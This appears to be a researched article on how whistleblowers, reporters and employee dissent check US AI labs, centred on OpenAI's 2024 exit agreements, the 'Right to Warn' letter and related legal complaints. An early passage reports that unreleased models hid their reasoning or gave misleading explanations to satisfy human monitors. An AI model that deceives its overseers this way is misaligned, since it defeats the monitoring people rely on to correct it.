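# Whistleblowers, journalists and employee dissent as a check on US AI labs

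## What insiders and reporters can do, and what US law protected before 2024

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports danger or wrongdoing at an organisation to someone inside or outside it who can act on the report. Much of what the public knows about frontier developers, or labs, in the American AI industry comes from whistleblowers and the journalists who publish their accounts. These labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. The subject drew wide attention in May 2024, when reporters revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to give up the right to criticise it. By late 2026 it included dismissals, lawsuits, several state laws and a bill before Congress.

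Insiders matter because few outsiders have any right to inspect AI labs. A US drug maker must submit trial data to a regulator before it sells a new medicine, and federal inspectors work on site at every nuclear power plant. No federal agency licenses the training of an AI model or routinely inspects a lab. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reviewed the usual substitutes (safety tests before release, outside audits, registration and accident reports) and found that the US had mostly not made them mandatory. Some states have since required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but the companies write those documents themselves. Third-party evaluators such as METR, which test a lab's models or examine its safety work, see only what the lab allows. At a White House meeting in 2026, the leading companies' executives promised to "self-police",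 according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

Nobody outside the companies has used the models that raise the most concern. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. Some of the unreleased systems had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Only people inside the two companies could have known this. The evidence is weaker because readers cannot check anonymous accounts against the test records, though the company replies quoted by IBTimes UK contain no denial.

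Congress faced the same problem in finance. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, it protected corporate whistleblowers after finding that employees are often "the only firsthand witnesses to the fraud". Whistleblowers are still not a substitute for rules. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* makes this argument while crediting them with exposing nuclear safety failures and unethical medical studies.

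### Exit, voice and the ways of speaking out

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what dissatisfied members of an organisation can do. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can use voice, which Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* summarises as any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs rather than escape from it. Exit can push an organisation to change by signalling that something is wrong. Voice is often more difficult and stressful, according to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, and it depends on how much influence people expect to have.

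An internal complaint to a manager or safety committee is the quietest way to speak up. It gives the company a chance to fix the problem and leaves a record that may later help prove retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment for reporting. A report to an authority goes to someone with legal power, usually in confidence. A leak goes to a journalist, and the leaker typically stays in the job and remains anonymous. In 2026, for example, someone leaked the text of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Critics could then attack it clause by clause, as Wiblin did in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*.

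Outsiders learn little from exit without voice. A researcher who moves quietly to a competitor may have objected to the safety work or may simply have wanted more money. A public resignation combines exit and voice, because the person leaves and explains why. It carries weight because the person gives up a job, but it also ends their access to new information. An open letter is collective voice, and signing as a group gives the signatories some protection. A contract that forbids former staff to criticise the company targets the combination of exit and voice, since it lets people leave only if they stay silent.

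Unlike a single employee, reporters can compare partial accounts from many people, keep their sources' names confidential, and ask questions to which a company feels obliged to reply. They cannot compel anyone to produce a document. The First Amendment broadly protects publishing truthful information of public concern, and California's constitution protects journalists from contempt of court if they refuse to name a source. An employee who gives a reporter the same information has no comparable protection.

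### How a disclosure becomes pressure

Insiders and reporters can probably influence a lab fastest through its staff and recruits. Few people can build frontier models, and rival labs compete for them. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He says such pressure has achieved remarkable results for modest effort. He is also campaigning for more of it, so his claim needs checking case by case.

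Customers and investors react to reputational and legal risk, but their reactions are hard to interpret. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in premarket trading on the day of the Axios story, but did not link the two. Regulators and prosecutors need a legal basis to act. Where they have one, insiders can help them a great deal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, by Bullock and Arnold's figures. No US agency has a comparable programme for AI dangers. If a dismissed employee or a competitor sues, a judge can order the company to hand over documents that it would never publish. Legislators can hold hearings and write laws, though slowly. After the Axios story, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the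 employees.

The results differ in how firmly they bind the company. If publication is the only result, people know more but the company carries on as before. A concession is a change that a company makes under pressure and is free to reverse, such as a new internal policy or a postponed release. A binding change is one that a law, a court order or an enforceable agreement requires. An unenforced law may still do less than a concession that staff watch closely.

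At each level, a harder question is whether the company would have done the same thing anyway. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The reporter's question may have prompted the disclosure without prompting the requirements. A reversal within days of a story would be stronger evidence that the story caused it, if managers had heard the same complaint for months and done nothing.

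### The law in early 2024

American employment is "at will" by default, meaning an employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. One exception is a protected disclosure, a report that an employer may not legally punish a worker for making. No general federal statute protects such reports by private-sector workers. Congress has instead legislated industry by industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* counted at least 18 such statutes in 2012, covering fields such as food safety and finance, but none dealt with AI.

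The financial statutes came closest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, bars a company with publicly traded securities from punishing an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of SEC rules (18 U.S.C. § 1514A). The report must go to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor. An employee who wins a retaliation case can get the job back, with back pay, interest and legal costs, and no contract can waive those rights. In early 2024 these protections helped staff at Google and Meta, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies. (Anthropic has since listed its shares.) Even at Google, a researcher who reported a dangerous model would have had to connect the danger to fraud to be protected.

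The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more generous terms, including double back pay and a direct route to federal court. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that those terms protect only people who have reported to the SEC. The employee who lost the case had complained only to senior management, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains. Yet about 80% of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had first raised the matter internally.

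SEC Rule 21F-17, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, and it expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule begins "No person", so it seemingly could apply to anyone, as the lawyer Bishop observed in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, and therefore to a private AI company. Employees cannot sue under it themselves, as Mondaq's *SEC continues to police confidentiality provisions for theoretical whistleblower suppression* notes in discussing an SEC case against J.P. Morgan Securities.

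State law mattered more in practice, since most frontier developers are based in California. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2021) bars employers from adopting any policy that prevents staff from disclosing information to a government agency, or to someone in the company with power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a breach of law. It also bars retaliation. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, calls the section the most important existing protection for employees of frontier labs. Besides breaches of law, the notice reproduced in CSU Dominguez Hills' *Whistleblower Protection Act* lists unsafe working conditions, which concern danger to staff rather than the public.

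New York had gone further. Its courts once required proof that the employer had actually broken a law, as in the New York Appellate Division's *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), but an amendment that took effect in 2022 removed that requirement. Under section 740 of the New York Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, employees may also report an activity that they reasonably believe "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section covers former employees and independent contractors too. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger or likely destruction of evidence. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, treat New York as the sole exception among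 the states. LawAI points to a similar Illinois standard, which took effect only in 2025.

Trade-secret law, by contrast, can discourage disclosure. Test results and training methods can be trade secrets, and stealing them can bring up to ten years in prison. A 2016 amendment to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Contracts can also deter employees from speaking out. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with public information, and OpenAI had tied one to vested equity, the share in the company's value that an employee has already earned. A court might refuse to enforce such terms against a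 genuine whistleblower, but LawAI argues that they can still deter people, who cannot be sure a court would refuse.

### Danger without law-breaking

Most of these protections depend on a violation of law. Bullock and Arnold use a hypothetical case to show why this is a problem. A routine internal test reveals that a new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. An employee confidentially tells the appropriate government agency, and the company fires them.

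It is unclear whether the company broke any law, so it is also unclear whether section 1102.5 or the trade-secret immunity applies. The employee could argue in court that the dismissal violated public policy, a claim that judges in many states recognise. But LawAI notes that even a lawyer often cannot predict the outcome, which makes the claim much less useful to someone deciding whether to speak.

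If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee, and a public account of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. The "substantial and specific danger" test is meant to limit these risks by excluding vague fears, and it has applied to federal employees for decades. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would extend the test to AI workers, while California's SB 53, also from 2025, uses a much higher threshold, "catastrophic risk".

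None of these provisions lists journalists as recipients. An employee who took the test results to a newspaper would have had less protection than one who took them to an agency, whatever law the company had broken.

### Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023

Employees had nevertheless changed AI companies' decisions before 2024 without relying on whistleblower law. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from it, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The timing makes it unlikely that Google would have left without the protest. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, however,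 and in February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

At OpenAI, by contrast, staff used their power to support the chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board. A non-profit board controlled the company and owed its duty to a mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

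Many signatories had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company holding together. A law firm's review, summarised by OpenAI in March 2024, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, so the letter did not overturn a safety decision. But it did defeat the board, the only body with the legal power to remove the chief executive, by using the threat to leave that gives dissenting employees their influence.

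## The OpenAI exit agreements exposed in May 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff showed how much they could achieve by threatening to leave. But to keep equity they had already earned, employees who did leave had to sign a contract that barred them from ever criticising the company and from telling almost anyone what they had signed. Few outsiders knew about these contracts until a journalist reported on them in May 2024. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI had released most of the people bound by them.

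### What a leaver had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which entitle the holder to a share of future profits. Staff treated them much like stock. A typical package combined a base salary of $300,000 with about $500,000 a year in units, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. A separate holding company managed the units under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). By default, a quarter of the units vested after the first year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

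Section 7.5(c) of that agreement required anyone who left to sign a general release of claims within 60 days. If they did not, the company would cancel all their units, including the vested ones, with effect from the day they left. A general release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, and an employee who read section 7.5(c) on joining would have had little reason to expect more than that. The "General Release" that OpenAI (2024) later gave departing employees contained such a promise, but it had 25 clauses and went much further.

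Under clause 1, departing employees kept their vested units in return for signing. OpenAI offered no severance pay or anything else they did not already have, which made the agreement legally weaker because a contract normally needs each side to give something new. In clauses 5 to 7, employees promised not to sue, expressly including over retaliation and whistleblowing. They could still give information to a government agency but gave up any money that might result, a term that former staff later raised in a complaint to the SEC.

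Clause 14, the non-disparagement clause, barred former employees from making "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It also protected the company's officers, directors, investors and affiliates. It had no exception for true statements and no end date. A former safety researcher could have breached it by arguing publicly, using only published information, that OpenAI had released a model too early. Former employees could speak if a court or agency ordered them to, but they had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly.

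Clause 10 required departing employees to keep the terms "completely confidential" forever. They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of them passed it on. This secrecy made the other terms more effective, because former colleagues could not compare what they had signed and job candidates could not learn about the terms from them.

A former employee who broke these promises was liable for all the damage OpenAI suffered, with no cap. If OpenAI proved the breach, it could also take back the units and recover its legal costs (clause 11). Disputes went to a private arbitrator, not a judge or jury (clause 20).

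The release lapsed if the leaver did not sign it within seven days (clause 24), though the underlying agreement allowed 60. After that week, the leaver still needed a release to keep the units but had no valid one to sign unless OpenAI issued another. According to Vox, a company representative refused one employee's request for an extra week to review the papers. Another employee, who had asked for two weeks, was told by e-mail that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

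OpenAI could also stop people who refused to sign from selling their units. The company was private, and holders could not transfer units without its consent. To sell, staff had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organised. One former employee later recalled that OpenAI had not let them donate their units or give them to a colleague. When one leaver rejected the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, he received new papers that instead warned he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units but had no way to turn them into money.

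### What silence was worth to Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the release. His vested units were worth nearly $2 million, about six years of the typical base salary.

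If he had signed and stayed silent, he would have kept the units and could have sold some at the next tender offer. By refusing, he stood to lose all of them after the 60 days ran out. Signing and then criticising OpenAI was the riskiest course, because he could have both lost the units and owed damages and legal costs. Even if a signatory put the chance of enforcement at one in ten, publishing a single critical article would have carried an expected loss of almost $200,000, before any damages. Most of the benefit of such an article goes to the public rather than the writer.

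The freedom he kept by refusing was also fairly narrow. Like other staff, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement OpenAI had employees sign on joining, so he could not disclose internal information. He had been ready to give up nearly $2 million mainly for the right to criticise the company using public information and to talk about the exit agreement itself. The right to talk about the agreement turned out to matter more, because most people who knew its terms had promised to keep them secret.

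One former employee, who later worked at the evaluator METR, recalled signing the agreement without seeing it as a threat. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, they said they had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and were "pretty sure" it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their units. The agreement probably had some effect on them anyway, because they wanted a reputation for keeping their promises. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the $2 million example overstates the pressure on some departing employees, and that the agreement could discourage criticism even from people who weren't worried about losing their equity.

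### From 14 to 23 May

On Tuesday 14 May, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced his departure. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the next morning that Jan Leike had followed within hours. The two had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever had also joined the board's attempt to remove Altman, which he later publicly regretted. Leike's farewell message was only "I resigned", in contrast to Sutskever's conventional one. People speculated for several days while almost all former employees stayed silent. On the morning of Friday 17 May, Leike explained that, in his view, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

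Later that day the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), which described an exit agreement she had seen, with its lifelong ban on criticism, its secrecy and its threat to vested equity. Piper presented the agreement as the reason former staff were not talking. That explanation fits people who had left months or years earlier better than it fits Sutskever and Leike, who had only just resigned, and Leike had criticised the company that morning.

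OpenAI did not reply before publication. Afterwards a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On Saturday 18 May, Altman publicly confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said that OpenAI had never used it, and promised to remove it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him. At this point OpenAI had also promised to leave vested equity alone, but it had not released former employees from the agreements they had already signed.

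Piper's second report appeared on Wednesday 22 May and drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, several of which Vox published in full. It revealed the signatures of senior executives, the seven-day deadline, the e-mails to departing employees and the threat over tender offers. That evening, Vox updated the story with a longer statement from OpenAI, which said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

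On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI confirmed this in a memo to former employees. It told them that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Under those terms, Kokotajlo would keep his units even though he had refused to sign.

### OpenAI's account and the documents

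OpenAI's defence had two parts: it had never taken anyone's equity, and its chief executive had not known about the clause.

Nothing in Piper's reports contradicts the first claim. She described threats to cancel units but no actual cancellation, and Kokotajlo's 60 days had not run out when her first story appeared. The claim is weaker than it sounds, though, because the company has no reason to carry out the threat if nearly everyone signs. OpenAI could also have shut a former employee out of every tender offer and still truthfully said that it had clawed nothing back. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not say whether someone who had refused to sign could sell.

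The second claim is harder to reconcile with the paperwork. Altman had signed the holding company's agreement on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Besides the 60-day rule, Piper found clauses that let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", cancel the units of anyone it dismissed and decide who could take part in tender offers. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release itself for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, then general counsel and by May 2024 chief strategy officer, had signed a departure letter under which departing employees were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their units.

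Altman may have signed the agreement without noticing Section 7.5(c), which is on about the fiftieth page of a technical document. It is less plausible that nobody senior knew about it. The letter signed by Kwon, the company's top lawyer, was short and plainly worded. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon accepted responsibility and wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. Some of the e-mails pressing leavers to sign date from that same spring. They may have been sent before his team caught the provision, but they show that staff were actively applying it as a policy. OpenAI did not give Vox a direct answer about how Altman could have signed a document containing the terms without knowing about them.

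### How many people OpenAI released

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of its past employees from non-disparagement agreements, but some observers doubted this. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff and estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released. The others' silence could mean that some were still bound by agreements they might not be allowed to disclose. Its main concern was former staff who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, including senior people at the US and UK government AI safety institutes, because the public needed to be able to trust their judgements of OpenAI.

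They proposed a workaround borrowed from internet companies, some of which publish a standing statement that they have never received a secret government demand for user data. If the statement disappears, readers can infer that the company has received one. Under the proposal, former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more informative. Several did, and some of them, including the research director of the UK institute, reported that they had never signed. The users took them off the list of prominent cases. The figure of 500 was therefore an upper estimate based on who had worked at OpenAI, not a count of signatures.

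Piper joined the discussion and wrote that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the memo had since told her they had been released, and she saw nothing they had in common that would explain OpenAI releasing them and not others. Many more had later confirmed their release to her. Nobody had contacted her anonymously to say they were still bound, and she thought it reasonably likely that someone in that position would have. She also thought a secret exception would be hard to hide and would gain OpenAI little. She said people who left before 2019 did not reliably receive the memo but could get a release by asking.

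Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements himself, explained the lack of announcements by saying that most people do not want to attach themselves to a controversy, and that many had no wish to criticise their old employer anyway. Another recipient thought they could not announce their release because OpenAI had freed them from the duty not to criticise it, but apparently not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. They wrote to human resources for permission and got it.

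Piper had the better evidence, because she had firsthand accounts from people in different positions, while the doubters were interpreting a silence that had several innocent explanations. Her sample was still limited to people willing to talk to a reporter. She acknowledged that the largest gap was the mutual agreements, under which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person leaving, because these stayed in force. She counted Sutskever's among them and thought that the former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic probably had them too. Frank views on OpenAI from these people would have been among those that carried the most weight.

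OpenAI told some former employees that it was "releasing" them from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because a company can change its intentions. The original contract could be amended only in writing signed by both parties, so even the stronger message may not have amended it. OpenAI would probably have had great difficulty enforcing a term it had publicly renounced, but the former employees were relying on its word and its reputation.

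### Anthropic's severance agreements

The affair led to questions about other labs' contracts. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the forum that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had also asked some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in early July that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity, but confirmed that it had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this practice conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

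McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear on the point. McCandlish added that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns about the company. This promise was narrower than OpenAI's release, since it did not clearly cover other kinds of criticism. But Anthropic's original terms were milder, because employees who refused them gave up a severance payment, while those who refused OpenAI's risked losing pay they had already earned.

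The review began nine days after OpenAI's memo, so the Vox reports very probably prompted it. But Anthropic did not announce the review, and the public learned of the old terms only after an outsider made an allegation about them.

### Why OpenAI gave way, and what it kept

OpenAI reversed its policy on the exit contract six days after Piper's first report. The reversal was complete for nearly everyone whose agreement was one-sided, and it is one of the clearest cases in which outside exposure changed an AI lab's behaviour. At least one departing employee had already challenged the terms through a lawyer, and the company had responded with a different threat. Kwon's message suggests that some change to the paperwork was coming anyway, since his team had already found the clause. That does not explain why OpenAI released people who had left years before. It announced their release only after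 the second report, four days after Altman had offered to deal with worried former staff one by one.

The disclosure was effective largely because it included documents. OpenAI could have disputed an anonymous account of pressure on departing employees, but not a letter signed by its own general counsel. People also didn't need to know anything about AI to understand why a company should not take back pay that an employee has earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

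Current employees also had a personal stake, because many held most of their wealth in the same units and would face the same terms when they left. Sources inside the company told Piper that her first report had caused a "firestorm" there. The staff who had helped to bring Altman back six months earlier now had a reason to press him. OpenAI could also give way without losing revenue or delaying a product, and the threat it gave up was one it said it had never carried out.

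No court or regulator had required this concession, and OpenAI kept much of its power over former staff. As of Piper's second report, it had not promised that people who refused to sign or who criticised the company could still take part in tender offers, and the holding company's agreement still gave OpenAI wide discretion over units. The confidentiality agreements also remained in force. The signatory at METR thought these did more than the non-disparagement clause to suppress criticism on safety, because they covered anything a person had seen inside a lab. The signatory also pointed to informal pressure, such as a lab becoming less willing to collaborate on research or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues.

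Leike had complained about safety, and OpenAI conceded nothing on that point in those days. On 17 May, the day he complained, the company confirmed that it had dissolved the superalignment team.

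## The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaints of former staff, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's memo of 23 May 2024 freed most former employees to criticise the company but left their confidentiality agreements in force. They still could not describe the test results or meetings behind their criticism. Over the next 18 months, some of them looked for ways around that limit, appealing to the labs, a financial regulator, the Senate, a federal court and two state attorneys general.

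### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of its 13 signatories, four worked at OpenAI and seven had left it. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Six people withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees, and Nanda was the only current lab employee who signed by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

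The signatories argued that labs knew things about their models' abilities, weaknesses and safeguards that nobody else knew. In 2024 the labs had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, and the signatories did not expect all of them to share the information voluntarily. Until governments supervised the labs effectively, current and former employees would be among the few people able to hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let employees raise a concern only with the company that might be failing to deal with it. Whistleblower law offered them little help because it focused on illegal acts.

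The letter's remedy fits its argument awkwardly, because the signatories asked for promises from the same companies that they said could not all be relied on to share information. Any such promise would have been only a voluntary concession. But asking companies could be faster than waiting for legislation, since OpenAI had just rewritten its exit papers in under a week, while Congress had passed no law on AI whistleblowers.

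Under the first of the letter's four principles, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had already conceded most of this, but the phrase about vested benefits went further, because it would also stop a company from excluding critics from tender offers.

The second principle called for a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Employees would need to be able to check for themselves that the company could not identify them, which they cannot do if the company runs the hotline.

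Under the third principle, companies would support open criticism and let staff take their concerns about the technology to the public as well, if they protected trade secrets. The trade-secret exception is large, and a cautious lawyer might advise an employee that it covers most of what they want to say.

The fourth principle caused the most argument. Under it, companies would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". It was the only principle that dealt directly with the confidentiality agreements.

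### Would managers stop talking to safety staff?

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who worked on safety, publicly objected to the letter within days. He thought releasing a lab's confidential information could itself be dangerous, and that the fourth principle would in effect let safety staff do so whenever they saw fit. He also predicted that managers on product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if they believed those colleagues might publish what they heard. Safety staff would then learn about problems later, or not at all, and fewer people inside the company would be able to stop a bad release.

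The signatories had anticipated part of this. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with an anonymous internal and regulatory process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to keep "their freedom to report their concerns to the public". They meant going public to be a last resort, but no lab had such a process in June 2024, so staff could have gone public immediately under these terms. The signatories also did not say who would decide that a process had failed. In practice it would probably have been the employee.

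The loss of access that Achiam predicted matters most at a lab where safety staff take part in release decisions. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google dismissed in 2021, told senators in September 2024 that companies usually leave such people out of the room when they make critical decisions. If she is right, the harm he described is smaller than it looks. A confidential route to a regulator would reduce it further, since a manager has less to fear from a colleague who may go to a government expert than from one who may go to a newspaper. But in 2024 no American regulator was responsible for receiving such reports.

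### How the labs answered

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee, though The Decoder noted that Altman sat on the committee. Both were internal, so neither gave staff the independent recipient for concerns that the signatories had asked for. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year.

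Google declined to comment to the *New York Times*, which had reported on the letter the day it appeared. Anthropic, which employed none of the signatories, did not adopt the principles either. But in October 2024 it promised in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage safety criticism, and added an anonymous way for staff to report breaches of the policy. No lab accepted the principle on confidential information, and the companies mostly agreed to what OpenAI had already been forced to concede in May.

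### The complaint to the SEC

By then, one or more whistleblowers had taken the exit agreements to the SEC. On 1 July 2024 their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, to press for an immediate investigation. According to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024), his firm had already filed a formal complaint asking the SEC to examine the agreements and any misconduct that they might have intimidated employees out of reporting. The *Washington Post* obtained the letter from a source in Congress and published its contents on 13 July.

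The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, whose text in the Code of Federal Regulations mentions confidentiality agreements but not criticism or reward money. The SEC has interpreted the rule more broadly in settled cases, where a company accepts a penalty and no judge rules on the interpretation. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged breaches. In their letter, the lawyers matched each one to earlier SEC cases.

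| What OpenAI's agreements allegedly did | An earlier SEC case the lawyers relied on |
|---|---|
| Banned disparagement without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC | Brink's, 2022 |
| Required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities | KBR, 2015 |
| Kept the agreements themselves secret, although they contained violations | J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 |
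| Made staff give up the awards that Congress created for whistleblowers | BlueLinx, 2016 |

The claim about awards looks the strongest, because the general release did make departing staff give up any award. The release's exception for reports to government agencies weakens the allegations about disparagement and consent, at least for that document, though the complaint also covered employment and non-disclosure agreements. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The smallest qualifying award is therefore about $100,000, which may matter to someone who expects to lose a career by reporting.

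OpenAI had two possible defences, both weak. The first was that it was a private company, but in 2023 the SEC had fined another private company, Monolith Resources, for making departing staff waive whistleblower awards. The second was that it had dropped the worst terms in May, but Kohn's firm pointed out that KBR, an engineering contractor, had agreed to correct its wording and still paid a penalty.

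Fines like those in these cases, $130,000 for KBR and $18 million for J.P. Morgan Securities, would have been small for OpenAI. KKC also asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, and to make the company tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report. The notice would probably have mattered more than any fine, because it would have reached people whom OpenAI's own memo had not reached or had left in doubt.

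No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements had become public by October 2026. The agency does not usually disclose its investigations, so it may have opened one. It has brought fewer cases over such agreements under the Trump administration, and it awarded whistleblowers only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall that Debevoise attributes partly to closer scrutiny of claims. It still enforces the rule, and in May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026). Federal law normally gives the SEC five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could still act on agreements that OpenAI used in 2023 and 2024.

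### What the senators got

The complaint had quicker effects in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblowing, received a copy of the letter from legally protected whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. He said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect".

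Five other senators, four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Altman first. The Office of Senator Schatz (2024) sent him their 12 questions on 22 July. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms that could penalise critics, such as a power to exclude them from tender offers. They also asked whether OpenAI followed the rules it set for its suppliers, which had to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels.

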